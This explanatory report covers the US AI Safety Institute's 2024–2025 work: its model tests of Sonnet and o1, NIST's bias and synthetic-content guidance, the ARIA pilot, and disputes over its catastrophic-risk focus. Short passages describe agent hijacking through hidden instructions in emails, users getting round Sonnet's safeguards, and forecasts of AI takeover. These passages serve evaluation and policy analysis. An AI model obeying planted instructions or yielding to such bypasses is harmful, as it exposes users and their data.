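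In the machine-learning test, a score of zero meant that the model had made no improvement, and 100 per cent meant that it had matched the best human result. The apprentice-level score for o1 is uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give 46 per cent in their technical report on the model, but NIST's summary has 36 per cent. The lower figure would put o1 behind the best comparison model instead of level with it.

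Some of the differences are only one exercise. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 public hacking exercises, and the best comparison model solved 14. The UK institute's Sonnet test had only 14 apprentice-level exercises, so the gap between 36 and 29 per cent was also one exercise. The result for o1 was clearer. It solved 18 public exercises, including every one that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had.

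Scores also depended on how the testers set up their software. In November the upgraded Sonnet scored 57 per cent for improving machine-learning models. It was also one of the comparison models for o1 in December, when the best of them scored 49 per cent on that measure. If the institute ran Sonnet again, its score fell from 57 per cent to 49 per cent or less in a month. The testers had tuned their agents for Sonnet in the first test, and in the second they had to work around o1's difficulties with tools and formatting. The error bars in the o1 report do not reflect such changes in design.

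In biology, the US institute asked Sonnet 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills. The questions covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. Sonnet did worse than human experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. It needed specialist software to do well on sequences, which the human experts had also been able to use. NIST found that o1 performed roughly as well in biology as the best earlier models.

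These results were weak evidence about bioweapons. Most work with DNA is harmless, and US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that they did not measure Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons. They suggest that studies of people doing real laboratory work with AI would better show how much a model helps. The UK institute did not publish its biological findings, so the public had only a test of ordinary research skills by which to judge perhaps the gravest danger.

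The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet, checking whether it would refuse harmful requests when users tried to trick it. The US institute chose requests about cyber crime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. The UK institute also included self-harm and fraud. Both found that people could often get round the built-in safeguards, as they could with other models at the time. The institutes did not assess other defences a company might have, and cautioned that the results could not establish the overall risk.

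Neither test had a section on bias, discrimination or privacy. The *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, lists bias among the company's own evaluations and mentions the government tests separately, without including their results. The argument for independent testing applies to bias too, although this division of labour was workable if people trusted OpenAI to examine its own product. By December, the memorandum had explicitly allowed the institute to test for bias.

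The two institutes acknowledged that they had little time with each model and spent much less on the tasks than it would have cost to pay people to do them, so more determined users might get better results. They warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release. In its summaries, NIST does not mention any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made in response. Even so, the tests gave the government early access and practical experience, which was valuable for a new office.

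### Smaller projects

In October 2024 the institute published a request for information on AI models built for chemistry and biology. Such a model might predict the shape of a protein or propose a new molecule, and may be much smaller than a general chatbot. The institute asked how developers assessed the risk that someone would use these models to cause harm, how they could reduce it, and what might happen when people combined them with general models. The misuse guidance did not fully cover this risk because it concerned large general-purpose models.

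In the same month, the institute and its counterparts in Britain and Singapore began testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public questions in mathematics and reading comprehension and on a set of questions in 14 languages. NIST acknowledged that some of the questions were already too easy to distinguish between good models, but the three institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. The exercise put into practice the international alignment that Kelly had promised in the summer. A test in many languages might reveal that a model serves some people less well than others, but the exercise was not a study of discrimination.

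On 20 November, as the international network met in San Francisco, the institute launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. The other members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to develop evaluations together and carry out joint red-teaming on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

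The taskforce spared the small institute from having to hire its own specialist in every kind of weapon, and it gave the other agencies a single partner that already had agreements with AI companies. Agencies cooperated in this way on the o1 test, although NIST does not credit the taskforce for it. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests and read records of the model's attempts so they could judge how realistic the exercises were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The institute had no comparable taskforce of civil rights agencies for testing models.

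In January 2025 the institute's technical staff also published a post on how to test AI agents for vulnerability to "agent hijacking". An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent may then follow them instead of its user's. The staff treated hijacking as a security problem, though it can expose private data.

### How much of the work was about catastrophic risk?

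The table sorts the nine outputs by their main subject.

| Main subject | Output | Risks it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | First misuse draft, July 2024 | Weapons and cyber attacks; also sexual images |
| Catastrophic risk | Request for information, October 2024 | Misuse of chemical and biological models |
| Catastrophic risk | Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, November 2024 | Biology, cyber attacks, AI development, safeguards |
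| Catastrophic risk | TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Weapons, cyber attacks, infrastructure and military uses |
| Catastrophic risk | o1 test, December 2024 | Biology, cyber attacks, AI development |
| Catastrophic risk | Second misuse draft, January 2025 | Weapons and cyber attacks; also sexual images |
| Other security | Post on agent hijacking, January 2025 | Attacks on AI agents and their users |
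| No single risk | Company agreements, August 2024 | A range of unnamed risks |
| No single risk | Joint test of Llama 3.1, October–November 2024 | General abilities in several languages |

By this count, six of the nine outputs were mainly about catastrophic risk, and none was mainly about bias, discrimination or privacy. The count treats the two agreements as one output and the two drafts as separate outputs. If the drafts are combined, the share is five of eight. The count leaves out NIST's work on generative AI and synthetic content, to which people across the agency contributed. It also gives every output equal weight, although testing a frontier model took far more work than writing a blog post.

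## Who did the work on bias, privacy and synthetic content?

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory did most of this work, mainly through its AI Innovation Lab, which managed the AI Risk Management Framework. The lab's staff wrote a guide to the risks of generative AI and ran a programme to test how AI systems behave with ordinary users. NIST's privacy specialists wrote guidance on sharing personal data safely. The institute and the lab both worked on synthetic content. The institute also housed a large consortium whose members were concerned with almost every kind of AI risk.

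### How NIST divided the work

Early plans gave the institute more of the broad agenda than it eventually took on. In *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, a set of workshop slides, Jake Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, described three pillars for the institute: the consortium, research, and putting scientific findings into practice. Research was to include guidance on authenticating content, and the third pillar was to include "profiles", versions of NIST's risk framework for particular uses.

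By June 2024 the profiles belonged to the AI Innovation Lab. The slides that Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kelly presented that month suggest this division:

| AI Innovation Lab | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|
| The risk framework and its profiles | Tests of frontier models |
| ARIA, a programme for testing AI in realistic use | Guidance on testing models and making them safer |
| NIST GenAI, which tests systems that generate content and systems that detect it | Guidance on detecting synthetic content |
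| Coordination of AI standards | Research on interpretability and new safeguards |

The division of work between Tabassi's lab and the institute is unclear in places. Synthetic content appears under both. Tabassi also listed the executive order's deadlines for NIST as a whole, including those for red-teaming guidelines and test environments, without saying which of the two was responsible for each.

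The Commerce Department made the division harder for outsiders to see. When ARIA began in May 2024, Raimondo said that "NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute are pulling every lever", according to CDO Magazine. In July the department credited the institute with draft guidance on risks from "generative AI and dual-use foundation models". The institute's draft was the misuse guidance, but a reader could easily have assumed that the institute had also written the guide to generative AI, which NIST released at the same time. The confusion mattered later, when Senator Ted Cruz used the guide to attack the institute.

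### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1, applies the 2023 framework to systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Like that framework, it is voluntary. NIST wrote it in response to the executive order, with advice from a public working group, and listed the AI Innovation Lab as the contact.

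The Profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The table lists them in NIST's order, but the grouping in the last column is not NIST's.

| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Catastrophic |
| 2. Confabulation | Falsehoods that a system presents with confidence | Content |
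| 3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotyping, and advice on self-harm or crime | Content |
| 4. Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and guesses about people from scattered facts | Bias or privacy |
| 5. Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions | Other |
| 6. Harmful bias or homogenization | Stereotypes, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too alike | Bias or privacy |
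| 7. Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust in a system, needless distrust, or emotional attachment | Other |
| 8. Information integrity | Misinformation and deliberate disinformation on a large scale | Content |
| 9. Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Catastrophic in part |
| 10. Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets | Other |
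| 11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults who have not consented | Content |
| 12. Value chain and component integration | Flawed or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers | Other |

At most two of the twelve risks are catastrophic. One of these is "information security", and much of the hacking and phishing it covers would fall well short of catastrophe. Two of the twelve risks concern bias or privacy, and four concern content. These groups overlap, since a hateful image may also reinforce a stereotype.

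NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw some evidence, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The list therefore omits loss of human control, which was among the dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST kept weapons on the list but was cautious about them, citing research in which chatbots gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. NIST did not apply its rule about evidence very strictly, because it also described the weapons risk as one that might arise "in the future".

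The Profile does contain advice on catastrophic risk. NIST suggests that companies plan tests for weapons and cyber abilities before they develop highly capable models, involve national security professionals, and prepare to halt work on systems with unacceptable risks. The institute's misuse guidance gives similar advice in far more detail.

The treatment of bias shows what the Profile offered that the institute did not. One of NIST's examples is an image generator that shows too few women, members of racial minorities or disabled people when a user asks for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. Suppose a publisher wants to use such a generator to illustrate a careers guide for schools. NIST's suggested actions would lead it through roughly these steps:

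1. Measure the problem. The publisher asks for many pictures of a judge and counts who appears in them. It also tries "low-context" prompts, such as the single word "leader", and counterfactual prompts, which change one detail, such as a person's sex, and leave the rest alone.
2. Look for the cause. The publisher checks whether the training data represent different groups adequately, and whether some other feature of the data acts as a substitute for race or sex.
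3. Consult the people affected. They may notice a demeaning stereotype that a count of faces would miss.
4. Reduce the bias. NIST mentions re-sampling, which changes how often particular examples appear in the data, and re-ranking, which changes the order in which the system prefers its possible outputs. It also mentions adversarial training, which uses difficult examples to correct a model's weaknesses.
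5. Compare the results with the organisation's own limits, and collect users' comments after release.

The second and fourth steps would be difficult for a publisher that had bought the generator. NIST notes that most developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data. The publisher could still measure the bias, complain to the supplier or choose another product.

NIST suggests statistical measures of fairness for systems that help make decisions. An employer that used a chatbot to sort job applications could check for demographic parity, meaning that the chatbot selects the same share of men as of women. It could also check for equalised odds, meaning that the chatbot rejects qualified applicants and selects unqualified ones at the same rates for both sexes. A tool can pass one check and fail the other, and NIST leaves the choice of measure to the organisation.

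NIST also does not say what the right result would be. The judges in the careers guide could match the present judiciary, the whole population or the publisher's hopes for the future, and no measurement can settle which is best. The Profile acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote about when a difference between groups counts as harm. It favours examples in which somebody ends up worse off than they would have been without AI. A chatbot that gives poor advice in a minority language, to people who trust it as much as English speakers do, fits that test well. The pictures of judges fit it less easily, since nobody loses a job or a service directly because of them.

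### ARIA and its pilot

The AI Innovation Lab also ran ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* describes it as a testbed for studying the risks, opportunities and effects of AI for "people and society". Reva Schwartz, the lead author of SP 1270, initially led the team. ARIA put her socio-technical approach into practice and addressed NAIAC's complaint about evaluations that ignored users.

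ARIA has three levels of testing:

- Model testing: testers give an application a fixed set of prompts to confirm that it can do what its developer claims.
- Red-teaming: people deliberately try to make the application break its rules.
- Field testing: people use the application for a realistic purpose, in their own words, and then answer questions about the experience.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The tests used three harmless tasks as substitutes for more serious risks. In "TV Spoilers", the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to respect a user's diet, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder"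 tested travel advice, which represented the risk that a system confidently states falsehoods.

The meal planner shows how the levels of testing differed. In model testing, the prompts were requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, followed by changes to suit a vegetarian or somebody with a nut allergy. Red-teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into a recipe. Field testers described their own diets and asked for whatever they wanted. NIST (2025) also counted it as a violation if the application withheld information it was allowed to give.

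The pilot produced 508 conversations. Reviewers made 964 risk judgements about them, and some conversations had more than one reviewer. They found a violation in 185 judgements and none in 445, could not tell in 111, and did not reach the question in the rest. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST labels "calibrated", they found violations in 49 of 267, or 18 per cent.

NIST also combined the reviewers' answers and the users' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable. It published these examples:

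| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because they performed different tasks. Comparing the levels is more useful. Application B did best on the fixed prompts and worst with ordinary users, while C did the reverse. An examiner who relied on fixed prompts would have underestimated the trouble people had with B. However, the differences may be partly due to chance, and NIST was still working on ways to show the uncertainty in such scores.

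Users and reviewers also disagreed. In field testing, A scored 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on reviewers' answers, while C scored 2.03 and 3.56. The gap is consistent with people overlooking the mistakes of a system they like, but the two groups answered different questions, and users were harsher than reviewers about B.

The pilot did not measure bias or privacy directly. If a meal planner fails to account for one user's nut allergy, that does not show that it serves one ethnic group worse than another. The harmless tasks let NIST test its methods without exposing anyone's medical records, but NIST would need different tasks to find out whether an application discriminates.

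Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems* reported that ARIA would inform the institute's work and that the consortium might later help run similar tests on a larger scale. But the institute's two tests of unreleased models in 2024 did not include field testing, and the ARIA pilot report came out only in November 2025, after the institute had been renamed. The programme continued, and NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

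### Guidance on differential privacy

NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Program issued the draft guidance on differential privacy that Biden had requested, according to NIST. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise to statistics, so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. The Census Bureau and large technology companies already used it, but buyers had no standard way to judge software vendors' claims. NIST wanted to help organisations assess these claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever identify a person in a database.

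Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025, about five months after the order's deadline and two months after Trump rescinded the order. The guidance covers data analysis in general, so it would be as useful to a hospital publishing patient statistics as to an AI company.

### Synthetic content

The two agendas overlapped most clearly in the work on synthetic content. A faked sexual image harms one person, a disinformation campaign can mislead millions, and a cloned voice can help a criminal get into a bank account. So people who cared mainly about individual rights and people who cared mainly about security could want the same research. The problem also suited a measurement agency, because researchers can test a detector on material whose origin they know.

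Kelly made synthetic content one of the institute's three pillars in March 2024. Nextgov reported that the institute's researchers would study watermarks and ways to establish where content came from and detect fakes. Kelly also wanted federal agencies to use these methods, with help from the White House budget office. She acknowledged many open questions, including "What should watermarking look like?"

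The main result was NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4), published in November 2024, which reviews existing methods and their shortcomings. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to make a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe. The tool's developer could have built in a hidden watermark, which stores information in the pixels and may survive as the picture moves between websites. The developer could also have attached signed metadata, a separate record of the picture's origin that other people can verify. The metadata can hold more detail than a watermark but may not stay with the picture. If the developer did neither, an analyst could use software that looks for other signs of AI generation.

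NIST does not recommend any of these methods as a complete solution. It says that researchers have not fully examined how well many of them work, and that most may be years away from wide use on mobile devices. Labels can also mislead, since a genuine photograph of a riot may carry a valid record of its origin and still deceive people if somebody presents it as showing a different city.

A separate chapter deals with sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. Developers can remove such material from training data, block requests for it and check a model's outputs. They can also compare images with "hashes", digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have confirmed. The Profile and the institute's misuse guidance also cover these images, and NIST AI 100-4 refers readers to both.

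The institute and Tabassi's lab probably produced the report together, but it is hard to be certain. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the institute announced it on 20 November 2024 as its first guidance on synthetic content. NIST's list of contributors includes Tabassi and three members of the NIST GenAI team, which she had presented in June as part of her lab's work, but the list does not give each contributor's unit.

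The announcement came as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco. The United States was the network's first chair, and the other members included Australia, Canada and the European Union. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the network chose three subjects: managing the risks of synthetic content, testing foundation models, and assessing the risks of advanced AI systems.

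Before the meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. This was slightly more than the institute's $10 million budget for 2024, although the network had many members and the money should not be counted as part of the institute's budget. The network also issued joint statements on its mission and on risk assessment, along with the findings of its first shared test, which used Llama 3.1. It did not treat discrimination or privacy as separate subjects. Synthetic content was the only existing harm on its list, as it had been in Kelly's plans that summer.

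### The consortium

The AI Safety Institute Consortium had the widest range of interests of any body connected with the institute. It had more than 200 members when Raimondo announced it in February 2024. Any organisation with useful expertise, products, data or models could apply. According to VentureBeat, successful applicants paid $1,000 a year and signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST. The Trump administration rewrote the terms of that agreement in 2025.

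The members were a varied group, as their statements to NIST show. They included METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and the Center for AI Safety. BABL AI, which audits algorithms for bias, and Benefits Data Trust, which hoped AI would expand "equity and opportunity" for people in need, also joined. Civic Hacker, a software company, said it wanted to build "anti-oppressive technologies". Amazon, BP, the Cleveland Clinic and California's technology department were also members. The statements were public and described what members hoped for, so they are poor evidence of what anyone later did.

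The working groups were narrower than the membership. NIST lists five subjects:

1. risk management for generative AI
2. synthetic content
3. evaluations of models' capabilities
4. red-teaming
5. model safety and security

The five groups closely followed NIST's tasks under the executive order. Neither bias nor privacy had its own group, but both fit naturally in the group on generative AI, since the Profile covers them. A bias auditor could also have argued for discrimination tests in the red-teaming group. Some members had volunteers in all five groups, including the LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI projects.

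Raimondo placed the consortium under the institute, but its members, according to NIST, worked closely with both the institute and the AI Innovation Lab. Their advice on generative AI could therefore have helped Tabassi's staff as much as Kelly's.

### Was the institute itself broad?

Other parts of NIST did most of the work on the broader trustworthy AI agenda. The AI Innovation Lab wrote the advice on discrimination and ran the tests with ordinary users, while privacy specialists elsewhere in NIST handled differential privacy. The institute's clearest contribution to this agenda was its work on synthetic content, which it shared with the lab.

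The institute's varied consortium gave civil-society groups regular contact with the government and AI companies. This lends some support to the view that the institute was broad by choice, and that a small office may achieve more by bringing experts together than by doing everything itself. But membership did not give a bias auditor the power to decide what the institute tested.

The arrangement worked best for a developer that read everything NIST published, including the Profile. A developer that dealt only with the institute would have learned very little about how to check whether its model treated people unfairly.

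## Why did some critics think the institute cared too much about catastrophe?

Complaints about the institute's interest in catastrophe began before it had a director. In December 2023, members of Congress questioned the quality of the AI safety research that NIST planned to fund. In March 2024, according to a news report, NIST staff were threatening to resign over an expected appointment. Academics argued that examining models alone could not make AI safe. These critics wanted different things, and some did not object to work on catastrophic risk.

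### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. They expected the institute to fund research at outside organisations and asked NIST to brief them on how it would do so. They wanted NIST to award the money transparently and to hold the recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, quotes much of the letter.

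The House lawmakers wrote that the AI safety field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from the criticism of subject matter experts. A group that mostly cites its own members' reports on bioweapons, for example, may repeat a mistake that any working biologist would notice. Researchers also disagreed about what AI safety covered and how to define its terms. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) lists other outcomes the lawmakers feared, including invalid evaluation methods and research that companies kept secret.

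A planned partnership between NIST and the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, prompted the letter. VentureBeat, citing Politico, reported that the partnership particularly worried the members and that NIST had not announced a competition for the grants. Neither Foushee's press release nor Nextgov's article mentions RAND, so the public learned of the connection mainly through Politico.

RAND attracted suspicion partly because of its donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, gave RAND $16 million for AI work in 2023, according to a later letter from Senator Ted Cruz (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). After the dispute, it gave RAND another $6 million, which Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Cruz also cited Politico's report that RAND staff had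 helped draft the part of Biden's executive order that gave NIST its safety tasks. RAND said it had only offered initial recommendations for some provisions.

The donations do not show that RAND's research was poor, and a funder worried about biological attacks might choose RAND for its expertise in the subject. But whatever anyone's motives were, an organisation that has helped to write a government programme should not receive money from that programme without competition. An open competition would have let rivals apply.

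NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and promised to respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a Wired story reposted by AIPressRoom. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on testing AI models, though Wired could not tell whether the letter had prompted this. It is unclear whether the RAND partnership went ahead. In 2024 NIST funded a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University through an existing grant programme. The centre's work was meant to match NIST's priorities, which included fairness, privacy and explainability as well as safety.

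The members did not ask NIST to study bias instead of catastrophic risk, though their letter is often treated as an attack on catastrophic risk research. They said they had long supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI, and their demand for sound methods would apply equally to a poor study of discrimination. One of them, the Republican Jay Obernolte, later tried to fund the institute through an appropriations bill, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI*. In June 2026 the same committee unanimously approved his bill to write the institute's successor into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

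Their criticism, however, applied most strongly to catastrophic risk, where direct evidence was scarcest. The members warned that good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, even without considering how people used the models in different industries. But Biden had given NIST 270 days for much of its guidance. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), published in the same month as the letter, took the opposite view of the schedule and called timely funding and research "of the essence". The institute's first tests gave the members' criticism some support, since a model's score could change considerably when the examiners altered their software.

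### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign because they expected the institute to appoint Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. They feared that his links with effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Longtermism, an offshoot of their movement, gives priority to humanity's long-term future.

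These ideas help explain the critics' alarm. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so a longtermist may value a small reduction in its probability more than a large reduction in unfair lending. An honest scientist who reasons this way could still choose to study very different subjects from a colleague who has spent years measuring bias.

The evidence for the story was thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two" anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say how many employees had threatened to leave, whether the sources themselves worked at NIST, or whether anyone had resigned. One source claimed NIST had rushed the hiring, and the article said the choice reportedly came from Commerce Secretary Raimondo. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when VentureBeat published the story.

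Some readers online soon suspected that the sources were outsiders, because a reporter would normally say if they worked at the agency. Others replied that an employee might want to hide even that. One reader thought the story was probably true in outline but would be misleading if only one or two people had made the threat, which seems fair. The report is reasonable evidence that somebody at NIST was unhappy, but weak evidence of the "internal crisis" it described.

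VentureBeat also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, in Christiano's defence. Kaushik pointed out that the executive order asked NIST to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and he called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. Christiano was a computer scientist, so the praise fits his experience of testing models better than any knowledge of weapons.

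Kaushik had some sympathy for the staff as well. He said NIST was used to careful measurement, and a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models was new to it. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away NIST's best scientists. On social media, though, he welcomed fast hiring because the order's deadlines required it.

When the Commerce Department confirmed Christiano's appointment in April, much of the coverage concerned his forecasts. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that he had put the chance of doom at "50/50". Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reproduces a fuller account from Ars Technica. On a podcast in 2023, Christiano had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which humans die. He added that the overall chance of doom might rise towards 50 per cent "shortly after you have AI systems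 that are human level". The shorter versions omit the "maybe" in his answer and the condition about human-level AI. Slashdot's headline is also wrong about his job, since Kelly ran the institute.

Such numbers are personal judgements that no experiment at the time could have confirmed, so staff at a measurement agency had good reason to dislike them. An examiner who expects disaster may also look harder for dangerous abilities than for other faults, or interpret an ambiguous result in the most frightening way. The best protection is to publish methods and comparisons that others can check, as the institute did for parts of both its model tests.

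The institute's later work does not suggest that Christiano turned his forecasts into official findings. On the podcast he had imagined AI systems that were deployed everywhere and trying to kill people, whereas the misuse guidance concerned human attackers. The model tests came closer to his concern when they covered AI development, but the reports contained no prediction of a takeover.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the President's order more than the appointment. She told Ars Technica that the order's "weird AI doomer discourse" had directed NIST to worry about "fantasy scenarios", though she thought NIST could probably have taken a different direction. Her description fits only part of the order. The idea that an AI system could escape human control was highly speculative in 2024, but criminals and governments were already breaking into computers, and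 it was sensible to ask how much AI would help them.

Some people from the ethics side of the field had more confidence in NIST. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat in February that NIST was "sort of the adults in the room". She thought putting the institute there showed that the government wanted science to come before politics, though she was more worried about money.

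### The April 2024 appointments

Raimondo appointed Christiano and four others on 16 April 2024. They joined Kelly and Tabassi, who was then the institute's chief technology officer. The table summarises their backgrounds and duties, as given in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Appointee and post | Background | Main duties |
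|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Led work on language model alignment at OpenAI; founded a non-profit research group on alignment | Test frontier models for abilities of national security concern; help write guidance |
| Adam Russell, chief vision officer | Social anthropologist; managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies | Shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders |
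| Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Lawyer; managed operations at another Commerce agency | Run staff and operations |
| Rob Reich, senior adviser | Stanford political scientist who writes about technology and ethics | Advise the institute; lead its contact with civil society |
| Mark Latonero, head of international engagement | Worked on NIST's AI risk framework and as a consultant to the UN's human rights office | Work with other governments and international bodies |

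The government probably would not have chosen this group if it had cared only about extinction. Reich, Latonero and Russell had all studied people and institutions, and Latonero had helped with the framework that made fairness part of trustworthy AI. Reporters covering the "doomer" appointment tended to mention these three near the end of their stories.

Their duties were less balanced than their backgrounds. Of the five, only Christiano had a job description that included testing models, and it specified national security. Reich could bring a civil rights group's concerns to the institute, and Latonero could raise them with foreign partners, but neither had his own testing programme to act on them. The appointments are good evidence that Raimondo wanted broad advice, but weaker evidence that she wanted equally broad tests.

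Reich already knew the argument between the two camps. In November 2023, two Stanford centres where he held or had held senior posts co-hosted a meeting of AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) says the meeting was meant to help AI safety reduce "present and future harms". The philosopher Seth Lazar, who helped organise the meeting, had recently co-written a prominent critique of AI safety.

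### Safety beyond the model

Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the usual technical approach to AI safety could not answer the most important questions. Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office under Biden. She and Lazar noted that large AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. In their view, only a sociotechnical approach could limit both present and future dangers. Schwartz and her colleagues had recommended the same approach to NIST for bias.

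A model that gives nurses good advice in every test may still endanger patients if a hospital uses it to justify cutting staff and leaves nobody with time to check its recommendations. An examiner who looks only at the model will miss this danger because it comes from the hospital's decision.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. If a chatbot describes how to make a dangerous virus, the harm depends on the user's laboratory skills, whether suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA, and how quickly doctors notice an outbreak. Someone could therefore accept Lazar and Nelson's argument and still think bioweapons deserved the most attention. In its misuse guidance, the institute partly recognised that harm depends on such factors.

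Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from a research organisation in New York, said policymakers too often described safety as purely technical. It recommended a paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who argued that a close-knit community of effective altruists and safety researchers had come to dominate public discussion of AI. The list also cited NAIAC's advice to the institute to take a broad view of safety, though this support was not quite independent because Data & Society's executive director sat on NAIAC.

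The list also included an article by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who found it contradictory to demand regulation of AI because of future catastrophes while leaving its present harms alone. If governments cannot prevent discrimination or cyber attacks today, she argued, they are poorly prepared to trace and control anything worse. Her argument is persuasive about institutions, since an agency that has investigated many small failures should handle a large one better. It is less persuasive about testing, because a team excellent at detecting biased lending would still have to learn how to measure whether a model helps somebody grow a virus.

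The White House had defined safety broadly before the institute existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes how the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under "Safe and Effective Systems". People who had welcomed the Blueprint could reasonably feel that the government had since narrowed its definition of safety.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to find out what AI safety researchers had studied. They searched two academic databases for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from influential work. After removing papers that were off topic or too narrow, they had 383 left.

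Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. Others covered poor monitoring, attacks on AI systems, and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group concerned undesirable behaviour and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety continued older traditions of safety engineering, such as those in aviation, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction. They warned that doing so could exclude useful researchers, mislead the public, and turn people who doubted the extreme predictions against safety measures in general.

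Their method favoured this conclusion to some extent. Their search for "robust" brought in many papers about ordinary accuracy. They acknowledge that they also left out most preprints and all the online forums where researchers discuss advanced AI. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the day Harris announced the institute. The review therefore shows that a large body of peer-reviewed work existed on everyday failures, but not how much attention the whole field gave to catastrophe. A count of papers also cannot settle which risks a government should examine first. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh themselves say that existential risk remains an important subject for research and policy.

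Their review also gives less support to Lazar and Nelson than it first appears to. Most of the methods it describes are technical, and its largest category consists of algorithms that researchers built and tested. The field had studied many kinds of failure, but usually without studying the hospital, bank or police force where the failure might happen. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call for more work on these settings.

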